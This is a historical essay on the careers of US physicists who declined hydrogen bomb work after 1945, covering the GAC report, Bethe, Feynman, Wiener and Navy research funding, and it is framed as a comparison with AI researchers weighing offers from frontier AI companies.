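# Career options of physicists who declined nuclear weapons work after 1945, compared with those of AI researchers today

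## What were physicists asked to do after 1945, and what counted as declining?

During the Second World War the United States gathered many of its leading physicists to build the first atomic bombs. Most of the senior ones returned to universities after the war, but the government still wanted their help with nuclear weapons, including, from 1950, the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Some declined and had long careers as professors, with research money that came largely from two federal agencies. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), a US Navy office created in 1946, paid for basic research in universities. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, ran both the nuclear weapons programme and a large programme of basic physics from 1947. Both used research contracts, under which the agency paid a university for work that a professor had usually proposed.

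Some AI researchers now face a seemingly similar choice about whether to help build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The offers come mostly from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, and include high pay, company shares and access to compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. A common view is that the physicists gave up little by saying no and that AI researchers have far weaker alternatives.

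### The weapons and the people in charge of them

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A uranium or plutonium nucleus captures a neutron, splits, and releases more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at the wartime bomb laboratory, explained to general readers in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950) that this reaction can start without great heat because neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them.

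A hydrogen bomb draws much of its energy from fusing nuclei of deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei's positive charges push them apart, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures, which physicists could practically reach only by setting off a fission bomb next to the fuel. Once a design can ignite the fuel, adding more deuterium makes the explosion larger. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) puts the cost of deuterium at cents per gram, against hundreds of dollars for the material in a fission bomb. Bethe worked through the effects of a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The radius of blast damage grows as the cube root of the power, so severe destruction would reach ten miles instead of one, and a single bomb could obliterate almost all of greater New York.

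Physicists used the name "the Super" for both the hydrogen bomb and its first design, in which a nearby fission explosion would heat a long cylinder of liquid deuterium until it burned.

The work went on at Los Alamos, a secret laboratory that opened in New Mexico in 1943. Its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, first thought he would need about three hundred people and ended with about three thousand, according to a memoir in Los Alamos Science (2003). Los Alamos was the first American weapons laboratory, a government-funded laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. A second opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Staff at either needed a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information. The AEC took over Los Alamos from the Army at the start of 1947, and the University of California managed it under contract. The General Advisory Committee (GAC), a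 panel of nine senior scientists and engineers appointed by the president, gave the AEC's five civilian commissioners scientific advice. Oppenheimer chaired it until 1952.

### From the end of the war to the first hydrogen explosion

Los Alamos shrank quickly after Japan's surrender, from a staff of 3,000 to nearly 1,000 by October 1945, according to the laboratory history *Los Alamos*. For the next four years there was little for a physicist to decline, since hardly anyone was employed to work on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, the physicist who pushed hardest for it, later counted three senior people who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of roughly eleven months.

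The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up debris from the test in September. In early October, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort to build the hydrogen bomb that would be comparable, if necessary, to the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller and two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, began lobbying in Washington and looking for recruits.

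The AEC asked the GAC for advice, and eight of its nine members met on the last weekend of October. In their report of 30 October (General Advisory Committee, 1949), they estimated that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but none of them endorsed such an effort. They pointed out that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that the bomb might be no cheaper than fission bombs for the area it destroyed. They also wrote that the destruction from a weapon of this size could not be confined to military targets, so using it would extend the policy of killing civilians much further than the atomic bomb had.

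They disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, as an example to others. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted renunciation to depend on a pledge from other nations, and believed that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any nation that broke it. Although their policy was milder, they used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light."

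That December one member, Caltech president Lee DuBridge, set out the military case in numbers. A bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys only about a hundred times the area, and he thought some thirty fission bombs would do the same job against any realistic target. Each Super would use up material and reactor time that could otherwise make about eight fission bombs. After allowing for further costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed, which seemed to him a small gain for a weapon useful only against large cities.

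People later disputed exactly what the committee had opposed. In 1954 a lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether the six had opposed only a crash programme. He answered that they had opposed the programme, as quoted in TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, but he also said the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Galison and Bernstein see a weakness in the advice itself, because the same committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and its members never explained why they turned against the weapon just as others called for speed. That earlier support also counts against *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), which describes a broad consensus among the wartime leaders, before the Soviet test, that the bomb should not be developed. In the minutes that Galison and Bernstein cite, Fermi urged in 1947 that the work go forward,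 and Oppenheimer went along with some unease.

President Truman did not follow the advice. The commissioners split three to two against the Super, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the leaders of the congressional atomic energy committee wanted it, and Truman approved it on 31 January 1950 at a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he said the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons." David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, had suggested the word "continue" so that nobody would think the agency was only then starting the work.

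The Korean War began on 25 June 1950. Within two weeks Truman asked Congress for $260 million for new plants to carry out his January order to continue work on the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, 1950). Physicists who accepted invitations to join the project that year were working on a bomb that nobody yet knew how to build. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe stated that there was no clear technical programme to follow in January 1950. Later that year, Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that the original design would not burn properly.

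In the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam got around the problem with a design that used radiation from the fission explosion to compress the fusion fuel. Los Alamos tested a device with this design, code-named Mike, at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. It was the first full-scale hydrogen explosion.

### Five acts that people call refusal

At the October 1949 meeting, Rabi predicted that the government would go ahead whatever the committee advised. According to Lilienthal's diary, he said the only question was who would be willing to join in. Physicists who were unwilling are hard to count, because accounts of the period treat several acts with different motives and consequences as one.

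Leaving a weapons laboratory was the most common form of declining, and it is the weakest evidence of objection. Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, an official chronicle written in 1946 and 1947, describe staff who would have liked to stay at Los Alamos but had promised themselves to other employers, and staff who did not want to risk staying at a laboratory with no settled future. Universities were offering large salaries. Some people left with troubled consciences, and others had had enough of Los Alamos, where the water lines froze for weeks in February 1946. Teller also left, for the University of Chicago, but he complained that Los Alamos was doing too little weapons work. Many who left also kept a connection to the work. In August 1946, 57 consultants met with staff from the bomb project's laboratories to review the technical programme.

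Declining is easier to identify when a physicist turned down an invitation. In October 1949 Teller travelled to Ithaca, New York, to ask Bethe to work on the Super. Bethe refused after a long talk with his friend Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such bombs would leave behind. Such refusals were not always permanent. Bethe joined the project after the Korean War began, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Fermi and Oppenheimer each changed position on the Super more than once between 1944 and 1949. It makes more sense to speak of physicists declining a particular job in a particular year than of a fixed group who refused.

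A third act is to refuse one weapon while advising on others. In October 1949 the GAC's members opposed the Super, but in the same report they called for more intense work on battlefield atomic weapons and strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a small fusion reaction to increase its yield. Bethe did the same as an individual. In his *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* he describes himself as a consultant to Los Alamos from 1946 onward, which includes the months when he was turning down the Super. Such people kept their clearances and access, and it is a mistake to count them as having left nuclear weapons work.

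Physicists needed some independence from the government to oppose a weapon in public. In November 1949, when word of the Super, or hydrogen bomb, reached the newspapers, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak about it. In March 1950 the AEC ordered its employees and consultants not to discuss even the unclassified technical side of fusion weapons, though it later modified the order. The GAC's members therefore could not make their case against the bomb to the public when it might have mattered. Garwin and Gottfried explain that Bethe could because he was not a government employee and had dissociated himself from the hydrogen bomb. In an April 1950 article, he asked whether a country that had always insisted on decency between nations could introduce a weapon of total annihilation.

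Finally, a physicist could be excluded from weapons work. The AEC declared Oppenheimer a security risk and withdrew his clearance in the security investigation of 1953 and 1954. Someone without a clearance cannot take a weapons post, so we cannot infer from his absence whether he was willing to take one. Physicists excluded this way do not count as having declined, though the government's power to exclude them put pressure on those who were still deciding.

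### The cost of declining

Economists who study bargaining use the term outside option for the best alternative open to a person who turns down a given job. For a physicist in 1950 that was typically a university chair with a research contract. The cost of declining is what the offered job would have given, less what the outside option gives. It has four parts:

cost of declining = difference in pay + difference in means of research + difference in standing + difference in political safety

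Each difference is the value of the offered job minus the value of the outside option. Pay includes any equity the employer grants. Means of research covers equipment, funding, assistants and, for AI, compute. Standing is colleagues' respect and the posts and honours that follow from it. Political safety is freedom from investigation, dismissal or loss of clearance because of one's opinions.

A person declines when their objection to the work outweighs their combined reasons for accepting it. The objection can be moral, as it partly was for members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC), or a judgement that the weapon is militarily useless or will not work.

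Any of the four differences can be negative. A weapons laboratory might offer a physicist a slightly higher salary, while a university offers her a new accelerator, good students and the right to publish. If she values those things more than the extra salary, and the posts are otherwise equal, she is better off declining the weapons work. She would do so even if she had no objection to it, so her refusal alone would not show that she acted on conscience. A physicist with poor alternatives may object strongly and still accept.

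The four parts have no common unit, so each person has to weigh them privately, and an outsider can at best say which parts were large and in which direction each one counted. People also have to estimate the total before they know the consequences. Oppenheimer recalled years later that when his secretary read the October 1949 report, she predicted it would get him into a lot of trouble. He signed it without knowing how much. The following sections assess the four parts, first for the physicists and then for AI researchers.

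## Who turned down weapons work, and what became of them?

Nobody kept a list of the physicists who declined to work on the hydrogen bomb. The surviving evidence consists of recruiters' letters, a few written refusals and the memories of people who accepted. Kenneth Ford joined the project in 1950 as a Princeton graduate student and later ran the American Institute of Physics. He recalled in *Working (and Not Working) on Weapons* that most of the physicists who were invited declined.

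By Ford's account, they had different reasons. Some opposed the bomb in principle. Some felt, only five years after the war, that they had done their share and wanted to get on with teaching and academic research. Others doubted that the work was urgent, even after the Soviet test. So a good part of the majority he remembered did not object to the weapon itself and may simply have preferred their university jobs.

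Ford was speaking in 2004, more than half a century later, and gave no figures. He had also been recruited himself, so he probably heard about most refusals second-hand. But the Harvard geologist Kirtley Mather (1950) described the same reluctance at the time. On 19 February 1950, less than three weeks after Truman's announcement, he said that the AEC was finding it extremely difficult to mobilise scientists for the hydrogen bomb, and that some American scientists had taken an informal vow to avoid any research whose basic purpose was destruction. Mather had little patience with them, but he understood their reasons. Certain scientists had put aside grave reservations about the atomic bomb during the war because Germany might get it first, and they did not feel the same compulsion about the Soviet Union.

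The only numerical estimate concerns John Wheeler, the Princeton physicist who supervised Ford's dissertation. Wheeler went to Los Alamos in 1950 to work on the hydrogen bomb, then set up a branch of the project at Princeton, called Matterhorn B, in the spring of 1951. According to *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019), he changed sites because it was difficult to get top scientists to move to New Mexico. Wheeler told Ernest Lawrence that since the men would not come to the work, "I have decided to take the work to the men." This did not help much. According to *The New Super* (Physics and History, 2020), Wheeler wrote to or telephoned 120 prominent theoretical physicists, and only one, the Berkeley astrophysicist Louis Henyey, agreed to come.

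The striking figure of one acceptance in 120 needs care, because Physics and History gives no source for it. It also cannot cover everybody prominent, since Wheeler was already counting on Princeton colleagues such as the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer. And it lumps together people who objected, were busy or never answered. Wheeler later remembered a team of around twenty, most of whom, according to Physics and History, had not yet had the chance to establish themselves.

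Wheeler's case shows how hard it is to sort physicists into those who accepted and those who refused. He was on sabbatical in Europe in late 1949 when the AEC asked him to join. In interviews that Galison and Bernstein cite, he said that he did not want to do it and put off the decision. Then, over breakfast in Copenhagen, Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. Wellerstein, by contrast, writes that Wheeler volunteered quickly after the Soviet test. If Wheeler's memory was right, the project's most energetic recruiter was reluctant to join for some weeks, and a count taken that December would have put him among the doubters.

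### The theorists whom Los Alamos wanted

The nearest thing to a list of candidates comes from Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos. He sent two messages about recruiting in late March 1950, one to Luis Alvarez and one to Brigadier General James McCormack, an AEC official. At that stage the project needed theoretical physicists more than engineers, since nobody knew whether the bomb would burn. Bradbury named the people he wanted and guessed at their answers:

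| Theorist | Where | Bradbury's expectation, March 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Julian Schwinger | Harvard | Would not come "as things stand now", but might if Harvard's president encouraged him |
| Richard Feynman | Cornell, moving to Caltech | "Pretty definitely 'no'", though somebody ought to try |
| Herman Feshbach | MIT | "Dubious", but worth exploring |
| Robert Karplus, Kenneth Case and two others | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | Open, if Oppenheimer would help to persuade them |

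These are a recruiter's forecasts, and they do not establish what happened next, particularly for the younger men. They are still good evidence, because Bradbury expected few acceptances despite having every reason to look for them.

He complained to McCormack, blaming the "absence of enthusiasm in men like Oppie, Bethe, Weisskopf" and their effect on the people they influenced. Oppenheimer directed the Institute for Advanced Study, where several of the wanted theorists worked. Bradbury described him as neutral so far, and wondered whether he and Wheeler could interview the young men together. Edward Teller had already approached the Institute. On 17 February he wrote to Karplus, to another young theorist, Joaquin Luttinger, and to Oppenheimer, hoping that Oppenheimer and the mathematician John von Neumann would explain to the young men how badly the project needed physicists.

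Secrecy and the reluctance of employers also hindered recruitment, apart from any objections of conscience. Universities and laboratories did not want to release their best physicists, and Bradbury asked for encouragement from a "very very high level" (he meant the president) to get Wheeler and Teller freed. He thought the most effective step would be for the AEC to tell scientists the real state of the hydrogen bomb work. A physicist outside the project could not learn that the problem was still open and scientifically interesting without a clearance, and he had little reason to apply for one until he knew.

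### Hans Bethe: refusal, then return

Bethe is the best documented case but the least typical, because he refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and later did. He was a professor at Cornell, where the Office of Naval Research (ONR) was paying for the nuclear laboratory's new accelerator, and he remained a consultant to Los Alamos on other matters. On 14 February 1950 he wrote to Norris Bradbury, the Los Alamos director, that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" and that he would take no part in any discussion of it. He added that he might decide differently if war broke out.

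In his April 1950 article, Bethe set out the moral half of this objection. He argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about means, such as labour camps, spying on friends and falsifying history, and that most Americans had little against the declared Soviet aim of a decent living for all. In his view, fighting the Soviet Union by killing millions of its people would give up what made the American side worth defending. Victor Weisskopf, the MIT physicist who had discussed the matter with him the previous autumn, wrote to thank him for the "ends-means argument".

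Others in Washington hoped to change Bethe's mind. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, had just confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and Lewis Strauss planned to show Bethe the parts of the confession about the hydrogen bomb. The FBI's director noted that Strauss believed this would "straighten Bethe out" and have a good effect on other physicists. Bethe told Barton Bernstein in 1984 that the Fuchs case had not changed his position.

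The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 led Bethe and other holdouts to agree, reluctantly, to consult on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe still hoped to find that the bomb was impossible, so that no country, including the Soviet Union, could have it. The design that Teller and Ulam produced in the spring of 1951 ended that hope. Bethe reasoned that Soviet physicists would find the same method, and he began to help in earnest. According to Garwin and Gottfried, he worked at Los Alamos for a total of more than a year between 1951 and 1953, leading a theoretical group.

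His reversal was less abrupt than it looks. Two days before he wrote to Bradbury, he had conceded on television that there was one reason to develop the bomb, which was that the Soviet Union might get it first and force the United States to surrender. Once he believed this could happen, his argument against the work was weaker by his own reasoning. He never became comfortable with the work. In a secret history of the project that he wrote in 1954, he still called the bomb's development "a calamity", and later in life he said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

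Hans Bethe's career continued to thrive. He was president of the American Physical Society in 1954. In 1957 he became one of the first members of President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. He argued there for a ban on nuclear tests, and he chaired the government committee that studied whether a ban was feasible. When the Geneva talks began in 1958, opponents of a ban limited him to an advisory role, though he was influential in it. President Kennedy presented him with the Atomic Energy Commission's Enrico Fermi Award in 1961, and he won the Nobel Prize in 1967 for his pre-war work on how stars produce energy.

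None of this proves that refusing had no consequences, since Bethe had done what the government asked by the time he received the honours. But a year of public opposition did not shut him out. Los Alamos wanted him back and gave him a leading position when he came. In 1995, at the age of 88, he called on scientists in every country to stop work on nuclear weapons, and wrote that individuals could still influence matters "by withholding their skills."

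### Richard Feynman: a refusal without a reason

Feynman led a group at wartime Los Alamos, then went to Cornell and never returned to weapons work. He never explained this in moral terms. His letters, collected in *Perfectly Reasonable Deviations from the Beaten Track* (Feynman, 2005), include several polite refusals. In April 1947 Los Alamos asked whether he would consult for ten weeks that summer. He replied that he expected to "loaf around a great deal" and saw no point in filling out the contract forms. In January 1951 Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist at MIT, wanted his help with intelligence work. Feynman told him that plenty of other ingenious people could do it just as well. He admitted that his position would be stronger if he could point to a task that used his physics directly, but suggested that physics might have some value of its own, since the country was not yet in a complete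 war.

The most serious approach to Feynman came from Wheeler, his former doctoral supervisor. Wheeler wrote on 29 March 1951, weeks after Teller and Ulam's breakthrough, which he could not describe in an ordinary letter. By then Feynman had moved to Caltech and was planning a year in Brazil. Wheeler put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more and asked him to join the Princeton project until at least September 1952.

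In part of his letter to Feynman, Wheeler argued that physicists could contribute more by working on nuclear weapons than on conventional ones. He estimated that the United States made about 4 kilotons of conventional explosive a day at its wartime peak. In crude energy terms, that is a fifth of an early atomic bomb, so 700 days of production equalled about 140 bombs. He invited Feynman to compare this with any newspaper's guess at the current output of atomic bombs. He wrote that good physicists might double the effectiveness of ordinary weapons but could make nuclear weapons five or twenty times as effective. He was trying to answer colleagues who would advise admirals on tactics in a war but refused to work on nuclear weapons because they enjoyed nuclear physics. He called this a "hair-shirt philosophy" and said that many nuclear physicists held it.

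Wheeler told Feynman that he could divide his time between weapons work and academic work. Failing that, he could fill in the enclosed clearance forms and promise to think seriously about joining if the emergency grew worse. Feynman replied a week later in three sentences. He was planning to spend his sabbatical in Brazil, knew there was a large chance that he would be unable to go, and did not wish to make any commitment for the following year until that was settled.

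Richard Feynman stated no moral objection when he turned down John Wheeler, his old teacher. He may have had several reasons and given the one least likely to start an argument. Judging by his letter alone, he preferred to keep his existing plans for the year, and he did go to Brazil. He stayed at Caltech for the rest of his life, received the Albert Einstein Award in 1954 and shared the Nobel Prize in 1965 for the theory of how light and matter interact, most of which he had worked out before Wheeler wrote to him.

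His letters also suggest how many other options he had. He decided against a move to Berkeley in 1947, and in December 1950 he turned down a post at the new Australian National University. With that many offers, he did not have to treat one from a weapons laboratory as special.

### Schwinger and Weisskopf

Schwinger, who shared the 1965 prize with Feynman, was a young full professor at Harvard in 1950 and had spent most of the war working on radar. Bradbury remarked that Schwinger might come if Harvard's president approved. Approval was unlikely, because the president, James Conant, had voted against the hydrogen bomb on the General Advisory Committee the previous October. Bradbury recorded no reason for Schwinger's reluctance. If he was right that Conant's approval could change Schwinger's mind, Schwinger had no settled objection to the weapon, but this was only Bradbury's guess. Schwinger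 kept his chair at Harvard, shared the first Albert Einstein Award in 1951 and remained an exceptionally productive theorist.

Weisskopf's opposition was much more open. He had been Bethe's deputy in the wartime theoretical division, and by 1950 he was a professor at MIT. Besides encouraging Bethe, he signed a protest of his own. Bradbury saw him as an influence on other physicists and did not list him as a candidate, so there is not enough evidence to say that he declined a particular post. He was president of the American Physical Society in 1960 and ran CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, from 1961 to 1965.

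### Refusing in advance

Other scientists ruled out weapons work before anyone offered it to them. Robert Wilson led the experimental research division at wartime Los Alamos. Unlike the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left in 1944, he stayed until the bomb was finished, and he decided after Hiroshima not to work on nuclear weapons again. He made this general decision in the mid-1940s, some years before the recruiting drive for the hydrogen bomb, so it is misleading to describe him as having refused to work on that bomb.

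Wilson was able to stay in large-scale physics without working on weapons. From 1947 he directed Cornell's Laboratory of Nuclear Studies, where he built a series of electron accelerators, the first with Navy money. In 1967, after two decades of avoiding weapons work, he became the first director of the AEC's new accelerator laboratory outside Chicago, now called Fermilab. The laboratory was one of the most expensive scientific projects of the AEC, which also built nuclear weapons.

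During the war, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked at MIT on predicting an aircraft's path so that guns could hit it. In late 1946 a Boeing engineer working on guided missiles asked for a copy of a report Wiener had written on the mathematics. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information is not necessarily innocent, and said he would not publish work that might do damage in the hands of militarists. The same month he withdrew from a Harvard conference on computing machines because the Navy was one of its sponsors.

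Wiener refused to work on missiles, not nuclear weapons, but he went further than Wilson by objecting to military sponsorship as well as military products. He could do without military money because a mathematician needs little equipment and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for his research on nerves and muscles with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, the book that made him famous. MIT kept him until he retired in 1960, and President Johnson presented him with the National Medal of Science a few weeks before his death in 1964.

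Ford, who had no doubts about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, later made a similar vow. The Vietnam War changed his view of his country, and around 1968 he told a small meeting of anti-war scientists in New Mexico that he would do no more secret or weapons work. He conceded that the decision was in a way moot, since he was doing no such work and did not expect to be asked. He made it publicly because he felt that otherwise he would always be free to change his mind. He later spent a sabbatical at Los Alamos, where the laboratory invited him to do unclassified research with its nuclear theory group.

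### The twelve signers of February 1950

Famous refusers are a poor sample because people remember them partly for their later success. A better-defined group is the twelve physicists who signed a public statement about the hydrogen bomb on 4 February 1950, four days after Truman's announcement about the bomb. They were in New York for the annual meeting of the American Physical Society. *Physicists and the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, prints the full statement and lists the signers' jobs.

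They called the bomb a means of exterminating whole populations and wrote that no nation had the right to use it, however righteous its cause. They also warned that the American decision would start a Soviet programme or speed up an existing one. But they asked the United States only to declare "that we shall never use this bomb first", and they accepted that an attack on America or its allies with the same weapon might force the country to use it. In their view, the only justification for developing the bomb was to prevent its use.

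Nobody who signed that was promising to refuse the work, so a physicist could sign and then go to Los Alamos with a clear conscience, as Bethe eventually did. The Society for Social Responsibility in Science went further, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950). On the day of Truman's announcement, the society's council telegraphed him that it opposed the bomb and wanted no decision without thorough public discussion.

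The table below gives each signer's post at the time and his position ten years later.

| Signer | Post in February 1950 | Position in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Allison | Director, Institute for Nuclear Studies, Chicago | Professor, Chicago |
| Kenneth Bainbridge | Professor, Harvard | Professor, Harvard |
| Hans Bethe | Professor, Cornell | Professor, Cornell |
| Robert Brode | Professor, University of California | Professor, University of California |
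| Charles Lauritsen | Professor and laboratory director, Caltech | Professor, Caltech |
| Wheeler Loomis | Chairman of physics, Illinois | Retired |
| George Pegram | Dean of graduate faculties, Columbia | Died in 1958 |
| Bruno Rossi | Professor, MIT | Professor, MIT |
| Frederick Seitz | Professor, Illinois | Head of physics, Illinois |
| Merle Tuve | Director, Department of Terrestrial Magnetism, Carnegie Institution | Same post |
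| Victor Weisskopf | Professor, MIT | Professor, MIT, about to head CERN |
| Milton White | Professor, Princeton | Professor, Princeton |

Ten of the twelve signers were still at their institutions a decade later, and the other two had retired or died. Their colleagues did not hold the statement against them. Four served as president of the American Physical Society in the eleven years after signing: Lauritsen in 1951, Bethe in 1954, Weisskopf in 1960 and Seitz in 1961.

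The government also kept working with them. Lauritsen sat with Alvarez and several generals on a panel under Oppenheimer that reported, within about a year of the statement, on the long-range aims of the weapons programme. The panel put fission weapons first and treated the hydrogen bomb as a distant prospect. Loomis took leave from Illinois in 1951 to become the first director of Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up to design air defences for the Air Force. Seitz was science adviser to NATO in 1959 and 1960. Counting Bethe, at least a third of the group did substantial defence work after publicly objecting to how the country was pursuing the hydrogen bomb.

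The group is a limited test of how refusing weapons work affected careers. All twelve were senior, and several ran departments or laboratories. Most had also done important war work. Bainbridge had directed the first atomic bomb test, and Tuve had led the development of a fuse that set off shells near their targets. Officials who might have suspected an unknown critic of disloyalty had known these men for years. Only Bethe is on record as refusing hydrogen bomb work, so the careers of the other eleven are evidence about the consequences of criticising a weapon in public, which may have differed from the consequences of declining to build it.

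### Physicists who left no record

The largest gap in the record concerns physicists who were young or obscure. A student who turned Wheeler down in person, or an instructor who ignored a letter from Los Alamos, had no reason to write it down, and no editor later collected his correspondence. Wheeler filled most of his Princeton team with physicists at the start of their careers, but nobody has published how many he approached. Without that number, we cannot say whether junior physicists accepted more readily than senior ones or whether Wheeler asked more of them. We also cannot compare the later careers of those who declined with the careers of those who joined.

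Ford's own decision shows some of what a junior person had to weigh. Teller pressed him hard to go, on the steps of the Institute for Advanced Study. Allen Shenstone, the head of Princeton's physics department, advised him not to go because, in his experience, too many graduate students who took leave never came back to finish their degrees. Declining could therefore be the cautious choice for a student. But Ford's supervisor, Wheeler, was leaving for Los Alamos, and Ford expected to see more of him there than in Princeton. A student of Wheeler's who objected to the bomb would have had to find another supervisor or make do with one two thousand miles away.

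Students also faced security checks where established professors did not. The AEC paid for fellowships in non-secret research, and Congress had recently required an FBI investigation and a clearance for anyone who held one. A young physicist who had never worked on weapons could therefore lose his funding over his politics. The National Research Council, which had run the program, refused to administer it on those terms. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AEC spent several months looking for a new sponsor before the groups of universities that already helped run its laboratories took over the fellowships.

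## Who paid for physics outside the weapons laboratories?

In 1950, university physicists relied on federal research money that had existed for only a few years. Before the war, the federal government had paid for almost no university physics.

### Private money and small machines

In the 1930s, private donors and foundations paid for the most expensive scientific instruments in the United States, which were telescopes. Most physicists had far less to work with. Emanuel Piore, who managed much of the Navy's research money after the war, recalled in *Physics funding* (1981) that experimenters largely built their own apparatus, with help from workshop mechanics and glass blowers. Private money also supported the fellowships that let new PhDs spend a year or two at another university, in America or abroad. Ernest Lawrence trained physicists at Berkeley who went on to build small circular particle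 accelerators, called cyclotrons, in departments across the country.

During the Depression, Congress cut the budgets of the federal scientific agencies by an average of 12.5 per cent, according to the historian Daniel Kevles, and state money for research fell sharply at the universities of California, Wisconsin and Michigan.

During the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that organised much of US weapons research, contracted with universities. The historian Roger Geiger explains that these contracts followed a rule of no loss and no gain, under which the government repaid a university's direct costs and added something for overhead. Physicists under forty did much of the work, and they came to expect large budgets and teams of technicians.

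Harvard's plans show how far expectations had risen. *Physics Between War and Peace* (Galison, 1988) cites a list from the archives that the physicist Edwin Kemble drew up for the university in December 1944. Kemble proposed hiring Julian Schwinger, spending $30,000 a year on running the cyclotron, and building a wind tunnel for $75,000 and a science centre for between $1.5 million and $2 million. Harvard had acquired so much free equipment from its wartime training courses that one laboratory had no room to store it.

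Universities could not pay for research on this scale themselves. The GI Bill covered tuition for returning veterans but not accelerators. Piore recalled that private donors, state legislatures and endowments could not keep up with the new cost of physics.

### Why the Navy stepped in

The Navy was afraid of losing its scientists. In the spring of 1944 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran OSRD, warned the armed services that his agency would close when the war ended. The Navy depended on it almost completely for new research. A few young reserve officers in the Navy secretary's office, whose chief called them his "bird dogs", did some of the planning for a replacement. In *The Evolution of the Office of Naval Research* (1961), published under the name The Bird Dogs, they reported that two of them had sketched a central research office by November 1943, with money from Congress and an advisory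 committee of leading scientists. In April 1944 some 43 research leaders from the Army, the Navy and OSRD met and agreed that the services would probably fail to hold the interest of the best scientists or to find enough money.

In July 1945 Bush proposed a civilian national science foundation that would support the best researchers and leave them alone. He opposed military domination of science in peacetime. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted federal research to serve social purposes, such as helping small businesses and controlling pollution, and wanted some of the money spread across the country. Kevles, in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995), describes these as two fundamentally different approaches. Congress did not create the National Science Foundation (NSF) until 1950. According to NSF's 2023 reissue of Bush's report, the delay allowed other agencies, including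 ONR and the AEC, to expand.

Piore noted that the Army, the Air Corps, the Navy and the atomic bomb project also had unspent war funds in 1945, and the Navy secretary, James Forrestal, helped arrange transfers for research.

Scientists were harder to obtain, because after four years of war many wanted to forget the Navy and return to their old work. Captain Robert Conrad, an officer with a technical background, toured the leading universities in the winter of 1945 to win them over. He and the Navy's lawyers had devised a new type of contract, in which a university would sign one general agreement and the Navy could add a "task order" for each project. The contract allowed basic research, which aims at knowledge rather than a particular application, and it allowed the work to be unclassified and the results to be published. Harvard, Chicago, the University of California, Caltech and MIT soon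 agreed. Congress made ONR permanent on 1 August 1946.

The Navy offered openness because it expected many physicists to stay away without it. Their reluctance therefore got them better terms than the Navy would have needed to offer eager scientists.

While Congress was still debating the bills for an atomic energy commission and a science foundation, Time magazine reported that thoughtful scientists were "thoroughly alarmed" at how many university researchers the Army and Navy were signing up. But physicists who later opposed the hydrogen bomb had helped to bring this about. The Bird Dogs list James Conant, Lee DuBridge and I. I. Rabi among the scientists who had persuaded the Navy of the value of research, along with Merle Tuve and Charles Lauritsen, who signed the public statement of February 1950. Lewis Strauss, who pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, had also backed ONR as Forrestal's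 aide, so people on both sides of the later dispute had agreed that the Navy should pay for open research.

### How an ONR contract worked

To seek support from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), a professor first sent in a proposal endorsed by his university. Piore, then on leave as head of ONR's Physical Sciences Division, wrote in *Investment in Basic Research* (November 1948) that ONR was receiving worthwhile proposals at about three times the rate it could support.

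The proposal went to the head of one of the division's eight branches, a civilian scientist who knew the subject and sought other opinions. ONR deliberately tried several ways of getting these opinions. For pure mathematics and astronomy, it relied on committees of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. For chemistry and nuclear physics, it set up its own committees, with members from outside the Navy. It sent electronics proposals to scientists in naval laboratories, because the Navy had its own experts in that field.

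The Office of Naval Research considered the merit of the idea, the ability of the investigators, the opportunities to train young scientists, and the university's background in the subject. It also considered how the research might serve the Navy's present and future needs. If the branch head was satisfied, he recommended the project to an executive committee, which asked the Chief of Naval Research to approve a contract with the university.

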